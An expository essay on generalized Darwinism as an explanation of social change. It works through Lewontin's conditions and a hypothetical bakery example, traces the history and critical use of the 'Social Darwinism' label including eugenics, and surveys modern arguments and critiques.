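# Generalized Darwinism and the conditions for selection explanations of social change

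## Variation, inheritance and selection as an explanation of social change

Generalized Darwinism is the claim that variation, inheritance and selection apply to any population of varied, imperfectly copied entities, including business firms and customs as well as organisms. Hodgson (2009), in *Learning From Early Attempts to Generalize Darwinian Principles to Social Evolution*, traces the idea to Darwin himself, who speculated that languages and the moral principles of groups might evolve as species do. Its proponents hold that the spread and disappearance of firms, customs and techniques can be explained in the same general way as change in a species, without reducing society to genes. Economists, sociologists and philosophers still disagree about whether this is possible.

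A hypothetical town has twenty bakeries. Four make sourdough, which rises with a live culture of wild yeast and bacteria, and sixteen use ordinary baker's yeast. Ten years later, half of the town's bakeries make sourdough. Several quite different processes could have produced this increase from 20 to 50 percent, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which one did.

Suppose a town has twenty bakeries, four making sourdough and sixteen making yeast bread, and the share making sourdough later rises to half. Six yeast bakers might have switched, each for private reasons such as boredom with white rolls or a doctor's advice. Or six might have noticed the queues outside the sourdough shops, hired an assistant away from one and copied the method. Or twelve yeast bakeries might have gone out of business, leaving four of each kind. In that case the share rose even though no baker changed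 a recipe and the town has no more sourdough shops than before.

### Change in the members and change in the mix

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin called the contrast between the first story and the last one between transformational and variational processes. *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin 1983) describes a transformational process as one in which a system changes because each of its elements changes. The stars evolve as a collection, for example, because every star passes through much the same life history, from the main sequence to red giant to white dwarf. Lamarck's pre-Darwinian account of the giraffe is also transformational, since it holds that the species got longer necks because each giraffe stretched. In a variational process, such as the one Darwin's theory describes, the elements differ from one another at the start, and the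 system changes because the proportions of the different types change, even if no single element does.

In a transformational theory, members that differ at a given moment have usually reached different stages of the same change, and some may be stuck. On this view, a yeast bakery is one that has not yet switched to sourdough. In a variational theory, change requires differences that already exist among the members.

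Changes of mind among bakers are transformational, and closures are variational. Copying is harder to classify because the answer depends on what one counts. Six bakeries changed, so the process looks transformational if one counts bakeries. If one counts baking methods instead, only their proportions changed, since sourdough gained six users and yeast lost six, but neither method turned into the other. A selection explanation explains a population's change by the differing survival or copying of its members, not by change within each member. Copying among bakers can therefore support a selection explanation, provided that the members are the methods and that bakers copied sourdough because it was successful. Hodgson sees vagueness about this as the chief weakness of the early literature. Most nineteenth-century writers who applied Darwin to society never made clear what, if anything other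 than individual people, was undergoing selection.

Lewontin himself doubted that social change is variational. Levins and Lewontin hold that all theories of human history are transformational, and that the evolution of organisms is the only historical process known to be variational. The first claim was too strong even in 1983, since the American economist Thorstein Veblen had written of a natural selection of institutions in 1899. The second is harder to dismiss, and most of the argument over generalized Darwinism concerns it.

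### Lewontin's three conditions

Thirteen years earlier Lewontin had given the proposal its most useful tool. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's argument down to three conditions, in a passage that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of evolution by natural selection. In plain words they are:

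1. The members of the population differ from one another, in their form, their workings or their behavior.
2. Members of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates in a given environment.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations, so that the offspring of prolific parents tend to be prolific too.

Lewontin wrote that the population will evolve while all three conditions hold. The second and third concern fitness, which here means the expected contribution of an entity or trait to the next state of the population.

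The bakeries meet the first condition from the start. They meet the second if sourdough shops close less often than yeast shops, open more branches, or attract more imitators. They meet the third if the branches and imitators of a thriving sourdough shop tend to thrive too, which is unlikely unless they also make sourdough properly.

Lewontin's conditions require a correlation between parent and offspring but no particular mechanism of inheritance, and he said explicitly that the correlation could be cultural. The conditions also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. Similarly, sourdough could come to dominate the bread trade in a growing town where every bakery prospers, if the sourdough shops opened branches faster than the others.

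Lewontin could point to selection among things far simpler than organisms. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had mixed RNA in a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and the raw materials for new strands. Occasional copying errors produced mutant RNA, and some mutants multiplied faster than the original and displaced it. When the mixture contained a chemical that inhibits copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the inhibitor both doubled every minute, so the mutant had an advantage only when the inhibitor was present. The three conditions held even though nothing in the tube was alive in the ordinary sense. But Lewontin found it remarkable how readily biologists accepted selection on units other than the individual organism when almost nobody had verified it by experiment or in the field. His caution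 applies at least as strongly to firms and laws, since researchers still have to check whether they meet the conditions.

A bakery that merely survives while others close fits the list of conditions badly, because it has no offspring to compare with a parent. Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, deal with this case by drawing on George Price's general mathematical treatment of selection. Price's definition compares an earlier set of entities with a later one. In what he called subset selection, the later set is what remains of the earlier one, as when a shopper picks apples from a fruit stall. In what Hodgson and Knudsen call successor selection, the later set includes copies or descendants. Both count as selection because the make-up of the later set depends on how the properties of the earlier members affected their success in their environment.

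Bakery closures alone could leave the town with only sourdough, but they could never introduce a kind of bread that no bakery made at the start. That requires new variants, which arise through invention or slightly inaccurate copying.

### Populations, replicators, routines and interactors

Four terms recur in this literature, and the bakeries give each of them something to refer to.

A population is the set of entities whose changing make-up we want to explain. Its members are of one kind and share an environment, so how well some of them do affects the proportions of all. The twenty bakeries are a population. A sourdough bakery in another country is not part of it unless people in the town buy its bread or borrow its methods. The baking methods used in the town are a second population, and the case of copying showed that we have to specify which of the two we are explaining.

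A replicator is something that is copied and carries information forward. The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term in 1976 to generalize the idea of a gene, and later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins held that good replicators have three properties: longevity (the type lasts through its copies), fecundity (a high rate of copying) and copy-fidelity. In the bakery case, the replicator is the method of making sourdough. A rival who never sees the method may copy it from the product, tasting the loaf, watching the shop and working backwards until she has a method that gives much the same result. Genes do not replicate like that, and whether such an indirect process counts as replication is disputed. Some philosophers would drop the term. Lewontin's conditions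 require only that offspring resemble their parents to some degree, and the encyclopedia treats exact replication as a special case.

A method that belongs to an organization rather than a single person is usually called a routine, meaning a regular, partly tacit way of doing something. The term became established in this literature through Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which explains how firms behave in markets and compares their routines to genes. In a sourdough bakery, one person feeds the culture at a fixed hour, a second divides the dough when it looks ready, and a third goes to the oven on seeing the shaped loaves. None of them could write down the whole routine. Hodgson and Knudsen insist that a routine is a capacity and not the activity itself, since the bakery still has its routine when it is closed on Sunday. The equivalent for an individual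 is a habit. They concede that habits and routines don't last as long as genes and are copied much less faithfully, but they think both last and copy well enough to count as replicators.

An interactor is an entity that meets its environment as a unit and whose success or failure determines which replicators spread. The philosopher David Hull proposed the term to replace Dawkins's "vehicle", which suggested a passive container for genes. In biology the standard interactor is the organism. In the town it is the bakery as a firm, which pays the rent, wins or loses customers and sometimes closes.

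Hodgson and Knudsen set conditions for counting something as an interactor. Its replicators must be parts of it, must deal with the outside world through it, and must be very likely to perish if it does. The interactor and the things outside it must be able to outlast one another. Its own properties must also affect how many successors its replicators can expect. A bakery with a staff of ten meets these conditions. If it goes bankrupt, its routines probably disappear too, while the flour mill and the bakers carry on. The night shift alone generally doesn't qualify, because it seldom survives the firm that employs it.

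The interactor is harder to identify when a firm is very small. A baker who closes in March and reopens across the road in April with the same sourdough starter has kept the method even though the business closed. Hodgson and Knudsen acknowledge that some firms go bust and reopen the next day with the same structures and staff. In a one-person shop, the baker is probably a better candidate for the interactor than the firm.

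### What selection might explain

Writers have offered selection as an explanation for several kinds of social change:

- Industries: in evolutionary economics after Nelson and Winter, an industry changes as some routines gain weight among its firms and others lose it.
- Organizational forms: Hannan and Freeman's *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, first published in 1977, argued that organizations resist change in their structure so strongly that models of competition and selection among them are needed alongside the usual story of adaptation.
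- Laws and customs: the British philosopher David Ritchie wrote in 1896, as Hodgson recounts, of a natural selection of ideas, customs and institutions that goes on independently of the selection of individuals, since a custom can die out while the people who practiced it live on.
- Technologies: Hodgson suggests that selection at the social level may help to explain why technology has changed so fast over the last few thousand years, when human genes have hardly changed.

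A rival account in each of these fields is that people simply learn, plan or change their minds. How much of a change selection can explain depends on how strong the selection is, how faithful the copying is, and how much time there is.

If yeast bakeries close at nearly the same rate as sourdough bakeries, and attract nearly as many imitators, then selection is weak and something else moved the share from 20 percent to 50. How strong selection must be to have a lasting effect depends on how accurately bakers copy one another. The biologist George Williams defined a gene, for evolutionary purposes, as hereditary information subject to a selection bias several or many times its own rate of change. The same standard can apply to a baking method. If imitators distort the sourdough method as fast as customers reward it, the success of the bakeries that use it will have no lasting effect on the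 town's bread.

The time selection needs can then be calculated. Lewontin describes an evening primrose in which one type of pollen fertilizes 2.7 times as often as its rival. If nothing opposes it, selection of that strength cuts the weaker type's frequency to a tenth in about 2.3 generations. By the same formula, a 10 percent advantage would take about 24 generations. If a bakery lasts ten years before it is replaced, that is some 240 years, and many other causes will have changed the town's bread by then.

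## Social Darwinism and the rejection of selection explanations in social science

The best-known objection to selection explanations of social change is that earlier attempts, now known as Social Darwinism, were false and cruel. The term refers to a group of doctrines, mostly from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, that used the language of evolution to explain, and often to defend, competition among people, classes, races and nations. Hardly anyone called himself a Social Darwinist. The name came from critics, who applied it to very different views.

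### Four claims under one name

The label covers at least four claims:

1. Social groups such as tribes, nations or races compete, and some displace others.
2. Inherited differences explain why some people, classes or races rank above others.
3. The outcome of this competition is progress, so whoever comes out on top is better.
4. The state should not interfere with the competition.

A person can hold any of these views without the others, and the four men historians most often associate with social Darwinism held different ones.

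The English philosopher Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" and believed in progress and a minimal state, but his account of how people improve was largely Lamarckian. *Origins of the myth of social Darwinism* (Leonard, 2009) explains that Spencer thought competition makes people exert themselves, exertion improves their minds and skills, and their children inherit the improvement. This is a transformational theory, like Lamarck's account of the giraffe, because society improves as its members do, without anyone having to be eliminated. By 1893, when he published "The Inadequacy of Natural Selection", Spencer was a leading defender of Lamarckism against the biologist August Weismann, who had cut the tails off mice and found that their young did not have short tails.

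William Graham Sumner, a sociologist at Yale, cared most about keeping the state out of the economy. He once defended millionaires as the product of natural selection, but Darwin hardly figures in his work. Hodgson (2004), in *Social Darwinism in Anglophone Academic Journals*, found a single mention of Darwin in Sumner's main treatise, *Folkways* (1906), and Leonard corrects this to "a few". Sumner also opposed the protective tariff, which suited American industry, and the Spanish-American War. Neither he nor Spencer, who condemned colonial conquest, thought that strong nations should rule weak ones.

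Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, came closest of the four to a selection explanation. In *Physics and Politics* (1872) he argued that early human groups with binding customs and habits of obedience defeated looser groups, so their customs spread. Bagehot defended liberal democracy and social reform. Hodgson counts him among the first to apply Darwin's core ideas to society.

Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, was the main proponent of the claim about heredity. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869) he showed that eminent men tended to have eminent relatives and attributed this to inborn ability, although such families also pass on money, schooling and connections. He later coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock by controlling who has children.

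Eugenics contradicts the claim that the state should not intervene, because it is breeder selection, in which people set the criteria, in practice officials and experts. Leonard lists economists and reformers of widely differing politics who supported it, American progressives above all. Henry Seager of Columbia University wanted to isolate or sterilize people who could not earn a minimum wage even after training. Royal Meeker, later the US Commissioner of Labor, favored a minimum wage partly because it would put such people out of work and so, he thought, stop them from having children. The British socialist Sidney Webb held that no consistent eugenicist could believe in laissez-faire, since he "must interfere, interfere, interfere!" Leonard concludes that practically no writer of the period endorsed laissez-faire, racism, imperialism and eugenics together.

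### How critics made the label and how it spread

The earliest known use of the term "social Darwinism" dates from 1877, in an article on landholding in Ireland. In his 1880 pamphlet *Le darwinisme social*, the French anarchist Émile Gautier attacked people who used Darwin to justify capitalism. He thought that Darwin's principles, properly applied, favored cooperation. For the next few decades, the term was used mainly by French and Italian critics of capitalist competition, nationalism and race struggle, and English readers encountered it chiefly through reviews of their books.

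In 2002 Hodgson searched JSTOR, an electronic archive of academic journals, for the term "social Darwinism". Of more than 42,000 articles and reviews in English published up to the outbreak of war in 1914, he found nine that used it. He found twelve more by 1929, and none between 1925 and 1931. Only one of these authors, Collin Wells, advocated anything by that name. His 1907 paper on "Social Darwinism" was about eugenics, which surprised the sociologist Lester Ward, who had agreed to comment on it and had expected a paper on the struggle of races.

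The historian Bannister, whose 1979 book began the revision of the standard account of Social Darwinism, reports that the *New York Times* used the term four times before 1941. In the 1988 preface to *Social Darwinism*, he asks readers to stop sorting people into Social Darwinists and others, and to look at how people used the label in debates.

Richard Hofstadter did most to give "Social Darwinism" its present meaning. His *Social Darwinism in American Thought* (1944), which has sold over 200,000 copies, began its main argument by presenting Spencer and Sumner as champions of selfish competition. According to Hodgson's *Social Darwinism Revisited* (2024), nobody writing in the journals had called Sumner a Social Darwinist before 1933, or Spencer before 1937. Bernhard Stern and Leo Rogin, two American academics sympathetic to the Soviet Union, were the first to do so, at a time when the Depression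 had discredited free markets. Earlier critics had mostly used the term against militarists, so Spencer and Sumner, who opposed militarism, had not been obvious targets.

Leonard found 49 articles and reviews with the term "social Darwinism" from 1916 to 1943, and 4,258 from 1944 to May 2007. Much of this increase reflects the growth of academic publishing, but the term still became between seven and eight times as common relative to the number of items searched. Hofstadter was not the only cause of the increase, since Hodgson's yearly figures were already rising during the war, from at most three before 1943 to five that year, twelve in 1944 and sixteen in 1945. But between 1944 and 1969, nearly a quarter of the items using the term also mentioned Hofstadter's book.

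Leonard thinks Hofstadter's book contains "two Hofstadters". One used "social Darwinism" as an insult for free-market economics. The other recorded that many reformers had used evolutionary arguments for racism, imperialism and eugenics, which he called "Darwinian collectivism". Readers remembered the first Hofstadter. Leonard counted fourteen uses of "Darwinian collectivism" and its counterpart, "Darwinian individualism", combined in the journals after 1944, eight of them in reviews of the book.

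In 2023 Hodgson repeated his search on an archive more than six times as large, with French, German and Italian material included. He found 126 uses up to 1939, only 37 percent of them in English, which amounts to 0.016 percent of the relevant items. The term was therefore rare everywhere before the Second World War. This settles how the label was applied, but it doesn't prove that the views it described were rare. For example, Joseph Le Conte, a president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, published a book in 1892 that argued, without using the term, that black people were an inferior and doomed race.

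Some historians therefore define Social Darwinism by its content. Mike Hawkins's 1997 history describes it as a world view made up of five beliefs, the last being that biological laws extend to culture. *Social Darwinism* (O'Connell and Ruse 2021) also treats it as a doctrine with a history. Hodgson objects that a historian who picks the defining beliefs in advance will always find people who fit. That is a fair criticism of Hawkins, whose definition includes the philosophers William James and John Dewey. Hodgson accepts that the racist and eugenic writings existed, and his criticism gives no reason to doubt it.

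### The break with biology

Many social scientists had begun to separate their work from biology well before 1944. The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked the evolutionary anthropology of the previous generation, which ranked societies as earlier or later stages of a single development. He also held that culture shaped human differences more than nature did, and he criticized eugenics. His student Alfred Kroeber argued in "The Superorganic" (1917) that civilization passes from person to person by a route quite separate from heredity. He imagined a French baby taken at birth to China and raised by a Chinese couple. The child would grow up speaking Chinese and no French.

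Neither Boas's argument nor Kroeber's counts against selection explanations as such. Boas was attacking the theory that every society passes through the same stages, which is a transformational theory and so a rival to selection. Kroeber's example of a baby raised in another culture shows that culture has its own channel of inheritance, which is one of the conditions for a selection explanation of culture.

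In sociology, Talcott Parsons was the decisive figure in this rejection. He wanted to rebuild the subject on European foundations and separate it from neighboring disciplines. In 1932 he used "Social Darwinism" to mean "the application of Darwinian concepts of variation and selection to social evolution", whatever its politics. By this definition, even Thorstein Veblen, a critic of capitalism who wrote about the natural selection of institutions, would be a Social Darwinist. Parsons rejected the whole line of thought in a footnote, without naming anyone who held it.

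Eugenics and Nazism then made the subject repellent. Eugenics had been respectable on the left and the right before the 1930s, but after the Nazi state sterilized and murdered people in the name of race, "eugenics" became, as Leonard says, a dirty word. He treats its decline as part of a wider hostility to biology in the social sciences. Hofstadter, writing during the war, went further than Boas and argued that biology was irrelevant to human social life. In his closing pages he calls ideas such as the survival of the fittest "utterly useless" for understanding society. By then the case against explaining society by genes had become a case against explaining it by selection, although the two kinds of explanation are different.

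Selection arguments returned gradually. The economists Armen Alchian (1950) and Milton Friedman (1953) used selection to explain why firms in competitive markets behave much as profit-seeking theory predicts. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1965) set out a general scheme of variation, selection and retention for cultural change, with no appeal to genes. Hannan and Freeman (1977) applied selection to populations of organizations. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson adapted the mathematics of population genetics to beliefs and skills that people learn from one another, and treated genes and culture as two interacting systems of inheritance.

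Hodgson thinks fear of the label slowed this revival, and points out that even Nelson and Winter's 1982 book mentions Darwin only once, in passing. He admits that the effect is hard to measure, and as a leading advocate of generalized Darwinism he has an interest in showing that its opponents had poor reasons. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, who died in 1950, gave another reason to avoid appeals to biology, which he thought would be of no use at all to economists.

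### What the history refutes

The usual inference is that because Social Darwinism failed, selection explanations in social science fail too. This follows only if whatever discredited the four claims also discredits the bare scheme of variation, inheritance and selection.

Some groups compete, and some displace others. Nobody has refuted this, though how often it explains anything is an open question. Pacifists such as Jacques Novicow and George Nasmyth rightly objected, mainly on moral grounds, to using group competition to justify war. Believing that groups compete also doesn't reliably lead to militarism. David Starr Jordan, a biologist and president of Stanford University, opposed the First World War because he thought it killed the fittest men and left the less fit at home.

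The claim that heredity explains the ranking of races and classes is false and morally repugnant. The ranking also did not come from selection. The sociologist Edward Ross, who coined the phrase "race suicide", complained that immigrants whom he considered inferior were having more children than Anglo-Saxon Americans. If they were, they were fitter than his own group in the technical sense, so his standard of quality did not come from selection. Refuting the hereditary claim does not refute generalized Darwinism, in which inheritance need not be genetic. In *In defence of generalized Darwinism*, Aldrich, Hodgson, Hull and colleagues (2008) complain that critics still take the scheme to imply that biology explains society.

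Selection does not imply progress, because it favors whatever does well in a particular environment, and that advantage can disappear when the environment changes. Spiegelman's resistant RNA outcompeted the original only while the inhibitor was in the tube. Veblen denied that social evolution tends towards the best result, and Ward thought that evolution rarely reached it in nature or in society. The further claim that the winners are morally better needs a separate argument.

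Laissez-faire is a policy, so biologists can't refute it. People rejected it for moral, political and economic reasons, and it does not follow from selection. Taxes and safety laws are as much a part of a firm's environment as the weather or the price of flour, so the selection scheme applies with or without them. Ward thought laissez-faire was mistaken, but he protested that the mistake had nothing to do with Darwin.

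Hofstadter reached much the same verdict in *Social Darwinism in American Thought*. He wrote that nothing in Darwinism "inevitably made it an apology for competition or force", and he thought the anarchist Peter Kropotkin's reading of Darwin, which stressed mutual aid, was as logical as Sumner's.

So the bare scheme survives, but that is not evidence for it. Lewontin's doubt that social change is variational at all is a separate objection, as is the complaint that "survival of the fittest" is true by definition. The case Hodgson and Knudsen have since made for the scheme must be judged on its own evidence.

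### Do the old dangers persist?

A critic can accept all of this and still worry, because logic did not stop Seager, Meeker or Ross, who were educated reformers with good intentions. A writer can also slide from description to approval within a single sentence. In 1907 Wells defined Social Darwinism as the appearance of new forms by variation, the elimination of those poorly fitted to the environment and the survival of the better fitted. Few scientists would dispute that description, but he then added that a race keeps its efficiency "only by incessant struggle and ruthless elimination".

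Selection explanations can also turn into moral justifications without racism. Friedman argued that firms that fail to maximize profits tend to disappear, so economists may treat the survivors as if they maximized. From there, people can easily come to believe that surviving firms are efficient, and then that their owners deserve what they have and the failed firms deserved to fail. "Fit" is a term of praise in ordinary English, and people still hear it that way even when a writer defines it technically. Saying that "the market selected" a result also makes it sound natural, even when landlords, lenders and legislators set the terms on which firms competed.

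A proper selection explanation makes it harder to treat survivors as deserving, which is the best reply to the charge of Social Darwinism. Anyone giving one has to identify the trait that led to success, show that the outcome depended on that trait and not on luck, and specify the environment in which this held. People who claim that winners deserved to win usually skip all three steps. Banning the vocabulary of selection would not remove the temptation to make such claims, since the anthropologists who ranked whole peoples as "primitive" relied on a theory of stages, and Spencer combined competition with moral improvement on Lamarckian grounds.

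This reply is right about the theory, but it protects people from being wrongly judged inferior only when someone investigates why some survived and others didn't. Suppose that twelve yeast bakeries close and the four sourdough shops survive. If the twelve rented from the same landlord, who doubled the rent, the closures are not evidence about the quality of the bread or the bakers. Someone who hadn't checked the rents could easily conclude that the town had chosen better bread and the better bakers had won.

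## The argument for generalized Darwinism

Modern proponents of generalized Darwinism define a certain kind of system and then argue that firms, customs and other institutions form systems of that kind. Hodgson and Knudsen set out this argument in full in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism* (2006) and later expanded it into a book, *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010). *In defence of generalized Darwinism*, which they wrote with four other scholars, restates the argument and answers critics by name.

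The claim has become narrower over time. In *Darwinism in economics* (2002), Hodgson offered Darwinism as a framework for the evolution of all open, complex systems. That would include the atmosphere, which is open and complex but has no members that compete with or copy one another. Later versions cover only what Hodgson and Knudsen call complex population systems.

### The premises and the conclusion

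A complex population system meets three conditions:

1. It contains entities of one type, which are alike in key respects but not identical.
2. These entities can die or decay. They need materials and energy to keep going and can't reach everything they need at once, so they face what Darwin called a struggle for existence.
3. They can keep workable solutions to their problems and pass them on to others.

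Hodgson and Knudsen conclude that an adequate explanation of how such a system changes has to cover where new variety comes from, how useful solutions survive and get copied, and why some entities last longer or leave more copies than others. These are Darwin's principles of variation, inheritance and selection.

The town's bakeries fit the premises well. They differ from one another, each needs flour, rent money and customers, and their methods pass to apprentices and to rivals who hire their staff. Customs fit less well, because a way of greeting people uses no materials or energy of its own, though the people who practice it do. Hodgson and Knudsen can reply that the struggle for existence belongs to interactors such as firms, and that habits and routines survive or disappear with them. This reply works for a bakery's routines, but it is hard to say which interactor carries a custom such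 as the handshake.

The premise that entities pass on solutions is partly an assumption. Hodgson and Knudsen reason that mortal entities would otherwise have to relearn everything with great effort, so they probably have some capacity to pass solutions on. But the usefulness of this capacity doesn't show that it exists, and many bakers have retired without teaching anyone their method. Researchers have to check case by case whether a given population copies solutions well enough.

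The conclusion follows almost by definition, since the premises come close to Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection. But Hodgson and Knudsen go further and hold that any explanation of why some customs last longer than others "must come under the general rubric of selection". That is too strong even by their own definition of selection, which requires the make-up of the later population to depend on the properties of the earlier members. If six bakers happen to die in the same winter and their shops close, the other fourteen shops have lasted longer, but not because of anything about their bread or management. *In defence of generalized Darwinism* explicitly excludes such chance outcomes, which biologists call drift. So the argument establishes that we have to ask why some members outlast others, but not that selection is the answer.

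### Always necessary, never sufficient

Hodgson and Knudsen hold that Darwinian principles are always necessary for explaining complex population systems but never sufficient. Natural selection alone can't explain why some birds are dull and others colorful. A biologist has to add that dull feathers hide a bird from predators, or that bright ones attract mates. Similarly, "sourdough spread by selection" leaves out most of what a historian of the town's bread would want to know, including whether customers chose it for its taste or because it kept for a week.

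The claim of necessity has met more resistance. Some economists think that self-organization, in which unplanned order arises from the interactions of many parts, is enough for a general theory of economic evolution. John Foster argued this in 1997. His 2021 paper, *In search of a suitable heuristic for evolutionary economics*, still favors self-organization and treats generalized Darwinism as a heuristic, meaning a guide to where to look.

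Hodgson and Knudsen reply that self-organization can explain how an order arose but not why it survived when others didn't. A weekly market may form in a town square without a planner, but that doesn't explain why it outlasted the market in the next town. They add that the biologist Stuart Kauffman, a pioneer of self-organization theory, wanted a "natural marriage" between it and selection. This is a good reply where several orders compete, but it doesn't apply where there is only one.

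### Generalization, analogy and reduction

Critics often object that firms have no DNA, no sexes and no fixed lifespan. *In defence of generalized Darwinism* gives the standard answer, which is that these critics have mistaken a generalization for an analogy. In an analogy, one domain is the model for another, so every difference between them is a weakness. The Phillips Machine, for example, used water running through transparent tubes to represent the flow of money through an economy, so its users had to ask where money behaves differently from water. A generalization covers several domains without using any of them as the model, so differences between them don't count against it. The laws of motion, for example, apply to planets, rockets and billiard balls despite their differences in size.

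Biology itself is varied. Some plants clone themselves by sending up shoots from their roots, and prions, misfolded proteins that make normal ones misfold on contact, spread without passing on DNA. David Hull argued that principles broad enough to cover all of this also cover social change.

Generalized Darwinists use the same distinction to reject biological reductionism, the view that genes or other biological facts explain social ones. If the principles are more general than biology, we can apply them to bakeries without mentioning a baker's genes. Hodgson, Knudsen and their co-authors respond to the charge of reductionism by observing that economists who reject generalized Darwinism deny the existence of social replicators, as reductionists do. This doesn't show that these economists are reductionists, since an economist who thinks people work out routines for themselves can doubt that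 routines replicate.

The comparison with physics makes the scheme look better supported than it is. Newton's laws came to be accepted as general because they predicted the motions of very different bodies. *In defence of generalized Darwinism* describes two ways to reach a general account of selection. Researchers could compare many known cases and extract what they share, or they could list the features that all evolving systems must have and reason from the list. The paper takes the second approach because social scientists don't agree on what is selected or copied in society. In 2001, Hull and two colleagues had tried the first approach with genes, the immune system and learning from reward and punishment, and had found it hard to define selection for all three without making the word meaningless. For now, generalized Darwinism is a proposal about how to describe social change.

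### Is the scheme too abstract?

*In defence of generalized Darwinism* also lists what would count against the proposal. Critics could show that social entities don't form complex population systems, that such systems can be explained without the three principles, or that applying the principles rigorously to society yields nothing useful.

The most persistent criticism of generalized Darwinism has been that it is useless. Vromen (2007), in *Generalized Darwinism in Evolutionary Economics*, points out that Hodgson and Knudsen want principles that are general enough to leave out everything specific to biology and that also guide economists towards causal theories. Each aim is reasonable, but Vromen argues that they conflict, because principles that general have too little content to guide economists. Three years later, in *Heterogeneous Economic Evolution*, he looked for an alternative in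 Godfrey-Smith's work on populations.

Levit, Hossfeld and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Darwinism as an Economical Theory*, call the scheme "restrictive and empty". They consider it restrictive because its proponents rule out other evolutionary mechanisms without examining whether they suit the economy. These mechanisms include orthogenesis, in which variation itself pushes a lineage in one direction, and saltationism, in which new forms appear in sudden jumps. They consider the scheme empty because it reduces Darwinism to three abstract words.

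The two complaints are hard to reconcile, since a scheme with no content can't exclude anything. The history of biology supports the charge of emptiness. In the early twentieth century, Darwin's theory was one of several rivals, and most supporters of orthogenesis, sudden jumps and Lamarckian inheritance also accepted that organisms vary, inherit and undergo some selection. They disagreed about how variation arises and how much selection matters. The three principles alone could not have settled this dispute, which biologists resolved in the 1930s and 1940s using genetics, fossils and studies of populations.

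Hodgson, Knudsen and their co-authors reply that "insufficiency does not amount to invalidity", and that the framework has content. For example, they distinguish contagion from inheritance. Laughter spreading through a room is contagion, because the people laughing gain no new ability. Learning to make sourdough is inheritance, because the apprentice gains an ability and can teach it to someone else. They also suggest that isolated groups produce new languages and customs for much the same reason that isolated populations produce new species.

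The first half of this reply misses Vromen's point, because he never said that the principles were false. The second half is better but thin, since linguists could explain how Latin split into French, Spanish and Romanian without a general theory of selection. Answering Vromen would take a case in which the scheme led someone to an explanation that economists would otherwise have missed. Neither the 2006 paper nor the 2008 paper works through one, and the 2008 paper describes the research program as still in its infancy.

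### Human nature as the link

The economists Ulrich Witt and Christian Cordes accept that biology matters to economics but think that Hodgson and Knudsen are wrong about how. Witt's "continuity hypothesis" is that natural selection shaped human beings, and that culture and the economy then developed by their own rules within the limits this had set. Cordes stresses the range of behavior that people inherit from their evolutionary past. On this view, an evolved liking for sugar can help to explain why almost every town has a shop selling sweet buns, and the explanation does not require a population of bakeries with different rates of survival.

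*In defence of generalized Darwinism* accepts the continuity hypothesis and says that all proponents of generalized Darwinism would too. It objects only to Witt's further claim that Darwin's principles stop applying once culture begins, arguing that such a sharp break is odd in a hypothesis about continuity.

Both sides can be right, since evolved tastes can influence what people buy while bakeries undergo selection. The important disagreement is about how much selection contributes to cultural change. Witt thinks that cultural change comes mainly from the spread of novelty, as people learn and adopt new things, and much less from selection. *In defence of generalized Darwinism* replies that Witt may well be right, but that he is making an empirical claim, that transmission change (change in a trait between original and copy, or in one entity over time) outweighs selection. George Price's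 equation for a population's change has a term for each.

This reply preserves the principles but limits how much they explain. If transmission change accounts for nine-tenths of what happens in an industry, variation, inheritance and selection all still occur there, but a selection explanation covers only the remaining tenth. "Necessary" then means that some selection is going on, which Witt has no need to deny. Hodgson, Knudsen and their co-authors add that without selection there would be no way to get rid of useless novelties. But a baker who tries beetroot rolls, sells none on Saturday and drops them on Monday has removed a useless novelty. If that counts as selection among recipes, the claim is true but fairly weak, because selection then includes ordinary trial and error.

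### Redefined terms and a rival label

That example raises the suspicion behind *Lost in Translation*, an article in the *American Journal of Economics and Sociology*. The article starts from Lewontin's distinction between transformational change, in which the members of a population change, and variational change, in which the mix of members changes. It holds that social change is mostly transformational and organic change variational, so a theory of both has a gap to bridge. It argues that Hodgson and Knudsen bridge this gap only verbally, because each of their three steps depends on a disputed change of meaning. They dismantle the idea of Lamarckian inheritance, adopt Price's equation and redefine replication.

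Scientists often redefine terms, so redefinition is a fault only if the new meaning excludes nothing or hides the original question. Hodgson and Knudsen's definitions exclude some things, such as drift and the spread of laughter. They also require that a replicator help to cause its copy, that the copy resemble it substantially, and that useful information pass between them. Some social cases will fail these requirements.

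*Lost in Translation* has a stronger case that the question is being hidden. Price's equation has a term for change within members as well as one for change in the mix of members, so it applies equally to a town where every baker changed her mind and to one where half the bakeries closed. That makes it useful for measuring both kinds of change, but its application to society can't show that Lewontin was wrong to think social change is transformational.

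The political scientist Shiping Tang objects to the name and to the loyalty to Darwin it implies. In *Toward Generalized Evolutionism* (2017) he calls *Darwin's Conjecture* a fundamental contribution to evolutionary social science, but says that the insistence on generalized Darwinism has overshadowed the book's more specific arguments. He proposes to generalize evolutionary thinking without tying it to Darwin. But Hodgson and Knudsen already define Darwinism broadly enough to allow Lamarckian inheritance, which Darwin himself accepted to a limited degree, and they leave the sources of variation open. The two proposals may therefore differ in little except the label. Social scientists who associate "Darwinism" with Sumner and eugenics may well prefer Tang's label.

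### History or evolution

In 1999 Lewontin returned to the subject with the historian Joseph Fracchia in "Does Culture Evolve?". They argued that evolutionary theories of culture use crude notions of how people acquire a culture and how its elements survive, and they questioned what anyone gains by replacing history with the metaphor of evolution. A person grows up within a language, a class position and a religion all at once, rather than picking them up one at a time like recipes, and some people have far more power than others to shape these conditions.

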